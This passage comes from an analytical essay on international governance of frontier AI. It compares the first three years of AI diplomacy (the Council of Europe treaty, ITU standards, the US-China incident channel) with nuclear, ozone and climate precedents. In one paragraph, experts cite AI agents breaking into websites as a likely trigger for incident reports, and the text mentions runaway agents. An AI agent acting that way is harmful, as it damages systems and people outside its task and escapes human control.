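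More may be happening in the ITU's technical workshops. In March 2025 the agency adopted a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built, and its backers are now turning it into a testing system. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the work. Bilel Jamoussi, an official in the ITU's standards bureau, called standards the most practical place to begin cooperating, because consensus on governance has been hard to find. Horowitz and Kahn recommended roughly the same approach, and whoever writes the tests will have some say over which models people regard as safe. But these standards are voluntary, so a government could adopt all of them and still let its companies release any model they liked.

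China has also been building its own international arrangements. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in the same city, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States is not part of these arrangements, and few of the partners build frontier systems.

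### The Council of Europe's treaty

One binding treaty on AI exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Non-members can join the treaty, and several helped to write it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part.

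Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also identify and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and report to a regular conference of the parties. These duties are typical of a framework convention, and they are general enough that a government would rarely be in clear breach of them. For example, a party must consider bans but can decide against all of them.

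The exclusions matter more for frontier AI:

- *National security*: a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law.
- *National defence*: the convention does not cover it at all.
- *Research and development*: systems that are not yet available for use are outside the convention, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
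- *Private companies*: parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to firms acting for them, but for other firms they may take "other appropriate measures" instead.

Together, these exclusions leave out much of what worried governments at Bletchley. A company could train a model able to help with biological weapons, and most of the work would fall under the research exclusion until the model was in use. An army or an intelligence agency could do the same under the first two exclusions. The defence of the convention is that its drafters were thinking about discrimination, surveillance, elections and the courts, not the risks raised at Bletchley. For those purposes the exclusions are narrower than they look, because police forces and welfare offices are fully covered.

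The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention when it opened in Vilnius in September 2024, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it becomes law between them. At the end of 2025, too few had ratified. The Council's treaty office publishes the current list. The United States looks unlikely to ratify under a president who rejects international control of AI in principle.

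The convention resulted from work that began before November 2023. The Council's drafting committee first met in April 2022, nineteen months before the Bletchley summit and about two years before adoption, with instructions to prepare a legal instrument. By the time of the summit, it was working from a full draft. The states involved would probably have adopted much the same text if the summit had never taken place.

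### Washington and Beijing

Officials from the two controlling states, the United States and China, have also talked directly. They met once on AI risks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not announce another meeting. The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) attributes the renewed interest partly to a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks reportedly planned for September as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

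It took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, has more detail from Bessent, who said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. He hoped to begin discussing protocols, which did not yet exist, to give both governments the same understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

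The leaders confirmed the arrangement at their summit on 24 September. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is the official American text, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

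Two days before the summit, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's remarks at the White House about keeping AI under human control. Their tone differed, but Trump did not contradict himself, because he was objecting to restrictions on what the two countries could build, and a dialogue and a telephone line impose none.

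### What the channel still lacks

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but so far the channel is less developed than that comparison suggests. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot warn the other about incidents it does not know of. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Triolo added that the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information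 passing through it. The reporting requirement may be the hardest of these to establish, because each country has to adopt it through its own domestic politics.

The experts VOA interviewed disagreed on where the threshold should be. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger, and such break-ins had happened that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach the two leaders quickly.

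With a low threshold, the channel would carry regular, minor reports, and officials would get practice in using it and in judging whether the other side was being honest. But each report would also show a rival something about the sender's systems and their faults. A high threshold would protect secrets, though the channel might then go unused and untested until an emergency.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the United States and China could agree on. He argued that neither had much reason to accept restraint, because the United States was ahead in AI and China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Sisson was a little more hopeful and thought even a modest agreement in November could be something to build on.

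### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the meeting in Shenzhen, where China was about to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, to advance the new dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he again spoke of an alert channel the two sides "had agreed to establish". Seven weeks after the earlier summit, there was still no word that the channel was operating.

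Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions no session of the dialogue, no exchange of testing methods and no progress on the channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

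The promised exchange took place if the White House meant the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times assumed in September, since AI came up there. The more natural reading is that it meant a working session between officials, like the one in September, because Bessent had spoken of senior officials meeting again in Shenzhen to discuss risks and the hotline. The published accounts do not confirm such a session, though a quiet one on the margins is quite possible.

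The setting was unhelpful because three days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms can rent in overseas data centres. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that both sides might want to start with something easy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

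The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This sounds like an extension of the Biden-Xi statement from nuclear weapons to all military force, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the 2024 statement, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Its scope is also uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent speaks first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, a much smaller category.

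Trump also met Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, on 19 November. Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi had discussed it that day. The most likely reason is that Trump opposes global AI regulation, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

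### Is anyone drafting a treaty on frontier AI?

No international body has a mandate to negotiate on frontier AI, and those that might have received one have other tasks. The UN panel writes reports, which resolution 79/325 requires to be non-prescriptive. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion, the institutes' network compares test methods, and the American-Chinese dialogue is for exchanging views. The Council of Europe had a negotiating mandate, but it predated Bletchley, covered a different problem and ended when the convention was complete.

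The nearest thing to an opening for a treaty comes in 2027, when the second Global Dialogue meets and governments review the Global Digital Compact. Governments are supposed to bring some common understandings on priorities for AI governance to that review. This resembles the General Assembly's 1988 request for "elements" of a possible climate convention, except that the plan for 2027 does not mention a convention. Asked about the chances of a treaty before the 2027 meeting, Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE told Stokel-Walker only that it would be "difficult".

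In theory the General Assembly could order negotiations over American objections, as it did when it approved the panel's members. But the country that builds most of the leading models would then be absent from the drafting. Similarly, a majority endorsed Baruch's plan in 1948 without the Soviet Union, and the plan was never carried out. A useful mandate therefore depends on the United States changing its position. China can more easily support a mandate while American opposition makes it unlikely that anyone will act on that support.

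### The profile after three years

| Milestone | Position on 1 November 2026 | When states reached it | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Reached | 1 November 2023 | Both signed |
| Standing body | Reached | 26 August 2025 | Both accepted its creation; the United States later voted against its members |
| Shared scientific assessment | Reached | 17 May 2024 | Both took part; the United States did not back the 2026 edition |
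| Negotiating mandate | Not reached | – | – |
| Binding framework | Reached in weak form, inherited | 17 May 2024 | The United States signed; China stayed outside |
| Binding limits | Not reached | – | – |
| Working verification | Not reached | – | – |

The binding framework is the entry most open to challenge. A stricter judge would leave it blank, arguing that the convention's exclusions leave out most of the danger that governments named at Bletchley. It stays in the table because the convention is a treaty on AI, it provides for ratification and meetings, and a party could in principle use it against a dangerous system already in use. It deserves less weight than the climate convention of 1992, which was written specifically for climate change and included the largest emitters.

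The American-Chinese dialogue and channel both began during this period, but they have no separate entry because the dialogue has no announced schedule beyond November 2026 and the channel has no agreed rules. Even a working channel would not count as verification, because each government would decide for itself what to report.

Several events fell after the window closed:

| Date | Event | Effect if it had come earlier |
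|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent describes the planned dialogue and alert channel | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | None |
| 19 November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States issue a declaration without AI | None |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent reports an understanding on military AI | A further joint declaration at most, and only with a published text |

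Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

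## The four records side by side

After three years, all four problems had a joint declaration, a standing body and a shared scientific assessment, and none had binding limits or working verification. The records differ only on the negotiating mandate and the binding framework.

| Milestone | Nuclear, November 1948 | Ozone, March 1980 | Climate, December 1991 | AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
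| Joint declaration | Reached | Reached, weak | Reached | Reached |
| Standing body | Reached | Reached | Reached, inherited | Reached |
| Shared scientific assessment | Reached, on a generous reading | Reached | Reached, inherited | Reached |
| Negotiating mandate | – | – | Reached | – |
| Binding framework | – | – | – | Reached, weak and inherited |
| Binding limits | – | – | – | – |
| Working verification | – | – | – | – |

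### Row by row

Each count starts with a *joint declaration*, but agreement at the UN lasted longer on some issues than on others. The General Assembly was still acting on climate without a vote in 1990, whereas on atomic energy it had split with the Soviet bloc within three years. AI looks more like atomic energy, because governments went from consensus in 2025 to an American vote against the scientific panel's members in February 2026. On 25 November 2026, after the three-year window had closed, a General Assembly committee passed a draft on AI governance by only 79 to 57, with more than forty abstentions. The United States and the European Union both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The comparison is loose, because that draft is about the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, not the danger named at Bletchley.

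AI was the slowest of the four to get a standing body. Governments created the atomic energy commission and the ozone committee within eleven weeks of their starting dates, and the climate panel already existed. The UN's AI panel took almost twenty-two months. Counting the network of safety institutes instead would shorten that to a little over a year, which is still the slowest. This appears to conflict with Bremmer and Schaake's claim of an exceptionally fast response, but they measured the time until a panel was promised, not until it was created. Chesterman recalls that governments at the UN's 2024 summit had no desire for ambitious new institutions and lacked the money for them.

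AI was the fastest to reach a *shared scientific assessment*, at just over six months, partly because its experts attempted less. The ozone committee estimated the expected loss of ozone, and the climate panel estimated warming per decade. The AI experts gave no comparable estimate. They can't fairly be blamed for this, since nobody has an agreed way to calculate one, but without an estimate, a government that wants to delay can do so more easily.

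Only climate had a *negotiating mandate*, though the nuclear commission came close. The nearest equivalent for AI came three weeks after the window closed and covered a narrower subject. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules, but they failed because the forum works by consensus, which lets any one government block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the text leaves open whether future measures would be legally binding, so the agreement would not have counted as a mandate even within the window.

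Of the four, only AI has a *binding framework*, the Council of Europe's convention, but it is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania's signature a month later brought the signatories to 21, by the Council of Europe's count. The EU was still the only one to have ratified by September, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Andorra, Georgia and Iceland signed on the opening day in 2024 but have no ratification date in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The fifth ratification is followed by a waiting period of at least three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic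 AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Even with four more ratifications in late September, the convention could not have entered into force before January 2027. The climate convention entered into force in under two years.

Portfolio borrows a term from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but for now governments mainly use it to express support. They get credit as soon as they sign, while ratifying would start the conference of the parties, where other governments could ask what they had done. A signatory is legally bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but that is a much lighter duty than carrying the treaty out.

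The rows for *binding limits* and *working verification* are empty in all four cases. Chesterman considers the absence of red lines the main gap in global AI governance, especially for systems that people could not control or contain. He is probably right, but nuclear, ozone and climate diplomacy had no international red lines after three years either, so the gap is poor evidence that AI diplomacy is unusually weak.

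### Why a total misleads

With one point per milestone, climate and AI score four, and nuclear weapons and ozone score three, but climate's fourth point should count for more than AI's. AI's is for a regional treaty that leaves out China, national defence and most research. Climate's is for a mandate with a deadline that every large emitter had accepted, and negotiators finished the treaty five months later.

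The lower tie is more misleading, because the equal totals suggest that the nuclear and ozone efforts were going equally well. In November 1948 the nuclear talks were deadlocked and the commission had already asked to stop work. In March 1980, by contrast, the ozone committee was revising its estimate every year with the main producing countries present, and governments were about to press for a convention.

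Removing inherited achievements does not fix the total. Climate, the case closest to a global treaty, would then come last with two points, while nuclear weapons, ozone and AI would have three each. Weights could correct that ranking, but there is no evidence for deciding how many declarations equal one mandate.

### Years from the starting date

Intervals show more than a yes-or-no profile because they include what happened after the third year. The figures below are in years from each starting date, rounded to the nearest tenth.

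| Milestone | Nuclear | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shared assessment | 0.9 | 1.8 at most | 1.7, inherited | 0.5 |
| Negotiating mandate | No single date | 4.2 | 2.0 | None after 3.0 |
| Binding framework adopted | 10.9 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 0.5, inherited |
| Binding framework in force | 11.7 | 11.5 | 5.3 | Not after 3.0 |
| Binding limits adopted | 17.7 | 10.5 | 9.0 | None after 3.0 |
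| Binding limits in force | 17.9 | 11.8 | 16.2 | None after 3.0 |

The nuclear column needs some explanation. Its framework is the IAEA's statute, which deals only with peaceful uses. A stricter judge would wait for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at 22.6 years. The test ban came out of separate talks that opened in 1958, which is why the column has no single date for a mandate. The treaty still allowed underground tests if the radioactive debris stayed within the country's own borders, as National Archives' *Milestone Documents* explains. (The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Counting that as the first limit would give 14.0 years, but no country was testing there.)

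Climate diplomacy was the fastest to produce a framework, by a wide margin. It was also the fastest to adopt limits, but the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, compared with about fifteen months for the Montreal Protocol and 66 days for the test ban. Ozone diplomacy was the fastest to make limits law, and climate was closer to nuclear weapons than to ozone on that measure.

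AI is ahead on the assessment. Its 0.5 for a framework is almost no evidence of a fast response, because the work was inherited. On the mandate, AI is already a year behind climate and will fall behind ozone in January 2028 if nothing changes. It is too early to call AI late on limits, because the fastest precedent took nine years.

### Other starting dates

All these figures depend on when the count starts, and other dates are defensible.

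| Problem and alternative start | Years to a mandate | Years to a framework | Years to limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Moscow agreement, December 1945 | No single date | 10.8 | 17.6 |
| Ozone: Munich conference, December 1978 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Ozone: first treaty talks, January 1982 | Already reached | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Ozone: Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Already reached | Already reached | 2.5 |
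| Climate: first World Climate Conference, February 1979 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Climate: Villach meeting, October 1985 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| AI: OECD principles, May 2019 | None after 7.4 | 5.0 | None after 7.4 |
| AI: G7 summit in Hiroshima, May 2023 | None after 3.5 | 1.0, inherited | None after 3.5 |
| AI: first Security Council meeting on AI, July 2023 | None after 3.3 | 0.8, inherited | None after 3.3 |

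If the nuclear window starts from the Moscow agreement, the first text the Soviet Union joined, it becomes six weeks longer, but no entry changes.

The ozone record depends heavily on the start date. If the count starts in 1985, governments agreed binding limits in two and a half years, which makes AI governance look feeble. People make roughly this comparison when they cite Montreal as proof that states can act fast, but it leaves out the eight years of work before Vienna. Starting in 1982 has a milder version of the same fault, because governments had already decided to negotiate by then. Even from that date, they missed the three-year mark for agreeing a framework by two months.

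The climate dates of 1979 and 1985 have the opposite problem, since both mark meetings of scientists. The climate count starts instead with a resolution of governments, which is inconsistent with starting the ozone count at a meeting of experts. Governments had chosen those experts, but this only partly justifies the difference.

The comparison between ozone and climate changes when both are timed from the same kind of event. Timed from expert meetings, in 1977 for ozone and 1979 for climate, ozone took less time to reach every treaty milestone. If climate is timed from Villach instead, ozone was still faster to a mandate and to limits, but slower to a framework. Timed from government meetings, Munich for ozone and resolution 43/53 for climate, the two are similar. Ozone took 2.5 years to reach a mandate and 8.8 to reach limits, while climate took 2.0 and 9.0. Climate's reputation for starting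 quickly therefore rests mostly on its framework convention.

The government pairing also changes AI's place in the comparison. Under that pairing, both environmental cases had a mandate within three years, while AI has none and ranks last with nuclear weapons. March 1977 is still the better-supported starting date, but the finding that ozone had no mandate is the least reliable entry in the main comparison.

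Counting from either of the two earlier dates in 2023 changes the AI result very little. The first shared assessment would have taken 0.8 or 1.0 years instead of 0.5, about the same as in the nuclear case and still faster than for ozone and climate. Neither date fits the rule well, because China is not in the G7 and the Security Council debated AI without agreeing a text.

If we start counting from the OECD principles of May 2019, the assessment took five years, which moves AI from first to last among the main records. The Council of Europe's treaty no longer counts as inherited, because the decision to draft it came after that date, but governments adopted it well outside the three-year window. States would also have gone 7.4 years without a global mandate, longer than ozone or climate needed from their main starting dates. The 2019 date better supports the view that AI diplomacy is slow,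 but its defect is that governments had not yet named a danger.

States did not agree binding limits within three years of any starting date except 1985 for ozone. AI still has no global mandate, whichever starting date is used. That is late compared with climate counted from 1988 or ozone counted from Munich, but not yet late compared with ozone counted from Washington, unless AI's count starts in 2019. AI's scientific assessment was unusually quick counted from any starting date in 2023, but not from 2019.

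### Did the third year predict the outcome?

At the end of year three, climate diplomacy was ahead, while ozone and nuclear diplomacy had no binding agreement in preparation. But ozone ended up with the strongest limits, which covered the main producers and became stricter at almost every review. Climate diplomacy produced a treaty within months, but its later limits did not cover the two largest emitters. The nuclear test ban did not limit the arsenals.

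A forecaster in March 1980, three years into ozone diplomacy, would have had little reason to pick it as a likely success, because the conditions now cited to explain the outcome were mostly missing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one of several works that explain the success, credits scientific consensus, identifiable substitutes, and economic arrangements that made the deal attractive to developing countries. In 1980 scientists were about to cut their estimate of the damage by a third, the easy substitutes were mainly for spray cans, and governments did not agree on the financial help until 1990.

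A mandate did predict a narrower outcome, a treaty text. Climate negotiators took 1.4 years to get from mandate to framework, and ozone negotiators took 3.8. The Council of Europe took about two years from its drafting committee's first meeting. The first limits came 7.0 years after the mandate for climate and 6.3 years after it for ozone. These figures don't depend on the choice of starting date. If states issued a mandate on frontier AI when they meet in 2027, the same pace would bring the first limits in 2033 or 2034. This projection is based on only two cases, and the plans for 2027 include no such mandate.

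Early institutions could also matter in ways a timetable doesn't show. In the Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and legal powers but rarely create them from scratch. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, governments worked mainly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. Ozone fits this pattern well, since treaty talks were already under way when scientists reported the hole. The nuclear case doesn't fit, because the UN still had an atomic energy commission when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, yet the shock led to no agreement there. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves note that the World Health Organization existed before COVID-19 but could not coordinate the response. A standing body may therefore help in a crisis, but the fact that AI already has one is a weak reason for optimism.

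Three cases cannot settle whether early progress helps. They can be ranked in only six ways, so early speed and later strength would match perfectly by chance one time in six. The ranking of outcomes is also open to argument, because a ban on atmospheric tests and a cut in CFCs have no common unit. None of the three had a promising start that led to nothing. The ozone and climate cases are also not fully independent, because climate negotiators copied the framework-and-protocol design from ozone.

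## How hard each problem was to agree on

Neither ozone diplomacy nor AI diplomacy had a negotiating mandate after three years, but governments deserve less criticism for this on AI because agreement was harder to reach. On ozone, governments in 1980 were discussing chemicals that spray-can makers had already begun to replace, and most of the producing countries were allies. On AI, governments in 2026 were discussing a technology that the United States and China both regard as a source of military and economic power.

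Allowing for a problem's difficulty is easy to abuse, since anyone can call a problem hard after negotiators have failed. It is fairer to judge difficulty by what governments faced during the three-year window, before they knew the outcome. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the six conditions statistically. In his preface to *The Study of International Regimes*, by Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), David Victor warned that conclusions from single cases and small samples had been difficult to apply elsewhere because researchers had not controlled for other variables.

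### Six conditions

The entries below are judgements about each window. Some conditions changed soon afterwards.

| Condition | Nuclear, 1945–48 | Ozone, 1977–80 | Climate, 1988–91 | AI, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between leading states | Severe and military | Mainly commercial | Over targets and money | Severe, commercial and military |
| States whose consent is essential | Two | About half a dozen | A dozen or more | Two, for now |
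| Verification | Very hard | Fairly easy | Moderate | Very hard |
| Cost of restraint | Very high, no substitute | Low for sprays, uncertain elsewhere | High, few cheap substitutes | Very high for limits on capability, low for reporting |
| Agreement among scientists | Strong | Partial, with wide error margins | Strong on the cause, weak on detection | Weak on the largest risks |
| Control by private firms | Slight | Strong, in a few chemical firms | Spread across whole economies | Strong, in a few AI and chip firms |

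Rivalry slows agreement because each state asks whether a deal would leave its rival relatively stronger, even if the deal would make both safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they too share an idea of what stability means.

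The number of essential states matters because each one has to be satisfied. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) treats the creation of a regime as bargaining in which states can use threats, promises and side payments to win one another's acceptance. The more states a regime needs, the more of these inducements are required. Developing countries, for example, joined the ozone regime in large numbers only after richer countries had agreed to help pay.

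Agreement on AI depends on fewer states than agreement on climate. That is an advantage, but when only two states matter, either can block an agreement, and a coalition of the others cannot easily make up for its absence. Levy and colleagues conclude that regimes can form and work without a dominant power. That is encouraging for most subjects, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the leading models.

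The economist Scott Barrett explains why the number can grow after an agreement. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Barrett stresses enforcement and "leakage", the movement of a polluting activity from countries inside a treaty to countries outside it. DuPont used this argument in the 1980s when it asked for the widest possible participation in a phase-out of CFCs. An AI company could also move its training abroad, but it would still need advanced chips.

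A state will not restrain itself if it cannot verify that its rival is doing the same, but an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other's secrets. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust. AI has the same difficulty. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. With CFCs, by contrast, governments could begin with production figures from a few manufacturers, and those figures had little military value.

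When scientists disagree, governments can choose the evidence that suits them, which slows agreement. Estimates of ozone loss fell between 1977 and 1982. According to Sunstein, American delegates said in 1982 that they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. *The White House and the Kyoto Protocol* (Tulkens and Tulkens, 2006) argues that American policymakers later cited uncertainty against climate science but ignored it in estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's cost.

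Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC production while scientists were still arguing over what had caused the ozone hole, so Wilkinson and colleagues go too far in claiming that international agreements cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk. But those governments had a common estimate of the likely damage to argue about, which AI negotiators lack.

Private firms can slow agreement because they have money to lobby with and know more than the governments that would regulate them. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI laboratories spend in a week. But a concentrated industry can also change its position quickly. DuPont moved towards supporting international controls in 1986, and Sunstein thinks it probably saw a market for new chemicals in which it would have an advantage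 over foreign producers. AI companies have no such incentive yet, because strict limits would restrict the same product they hope to sell next.

Together, these conditions fit the later history better than the first three years. Climate was harder than ozone because more states were essential and the costs were far higher, and its eventual limits were weaker. Yet climate negotiators obtained a mandate in half the time ozone negotiators took. A likely reason is that governments give up very little when they agree to negotiate, or even when they accept a framework convention, so the cost of restraint matters less at that stage.

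### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, attributes the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols mainly to their expected effects on the United States. His figures for Montreal came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and those for Kyoto came from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Expected effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
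|---|---|---|
| Benefits if the treaty operates | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Benefits if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Net result of acting alone | +1,352 | −325 |

The Montreal Protocol's expected benefits were about 170 times its costs, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's expected costs were about 27 times its benefits. The EPA's calculation for Montreal rested on a projection that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165. The Council of Economic Advisers, which reports to the president, also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Its study helped settle an argument in the Reagan administration between the EPA and a sceptical budget office.

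International agreements often have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by leaving restraint to others, although all would be better off if everyone held back. According to Sunstein, the United States did not face this problem over ozone, because it would have gained even by acting alone. But it still needed other countries in the long run. Without controls, the ozone layer was expected to shrink by half by 2100. American action alone would have reduced that loss only to 49 per cent, while the treaty would reduce it to 1.2 per cent.

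Kyoto looked like a bad bargain because it would cost the United States a great deal and do little to reduce warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it did not limit emissions from China, India and other developing countries. Their cost estimate depended heavily on how freely countries could trade emission permits, ranging from $91 billion with global trading to $852 billion with no effective trading. The $325 billion in the table assumes trading among industrialised countries.

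The US government's own estimates of Kyoto's cost conflicted, so officials could find a figure to support a case for or against it. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill by 2010. The Department of Energy expected electricity prices to rise by 20 to 86 per cent.

There are good objections to this explanation. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replies that Sunstein underestimates a basic difference between the problems: climate change results from far more activities and requires much broader and deeper measures. According to the editors' summary of the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Magraw also doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that total national costs and benefits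 do not always drive policy, so they are a poor guide to what American politicians will do. A small industry that expects heavy losses may lobby harder than a large public that expects modest gains.

Sunstein accepts part of this. He claims only that senators had a rough sense of the costs and benefits, not that they worked from these tables, and he warns that two treaties are a small basis for general conclusions. The estimates also came too late to explain the first three years of either case, so they are better evidence about binding limits than about early diplomacy. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the 1992 climate convention, which had no binding limits. Five years later, its Senate voted unanimously against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing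 countries.

There is no agreed way to produce such figures for AI, so governments rely on beliefs about what they would lose. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a race for AI so capable that its owner would gain an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this will see a limit on capability as an almost infinite loss. The same belief gives it much less reason to refuse a duty to report accidents, because reporting would not stop any company from training a better model.

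### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chesterman writes that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, and he connects the IAEA with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wilkinson and colleagues claim more cautiously that lasting regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. In their account, a highly visible shock concentrates harm and attention, changes how political leaders see costs and benefits, and weakens those who could block a decision. This opening for agreement is temporary, and they accept that many crises lead to nothing.

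The three detailed case studies are the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, and COVID-19. They are useful for finding out why some responses work better than others. But all three begin with a crisis, so they cannot show whether states would have agreed without one. For that, we need to look at agreements that did not follow a comparable shock.

Before the climate convention, the hot summer of 1988 and the ozone hole had drawn attention to the atmosphere, but neither was comparable to a war or a reactor explosion. If a hot summer counts as a crisis, almost every agreement follows one, and the theory that agreements need a crisis cannot be disproved. Governments also decided to negotiate on ozone, and adopted the Vienna Convention, before scientists reported the hole.

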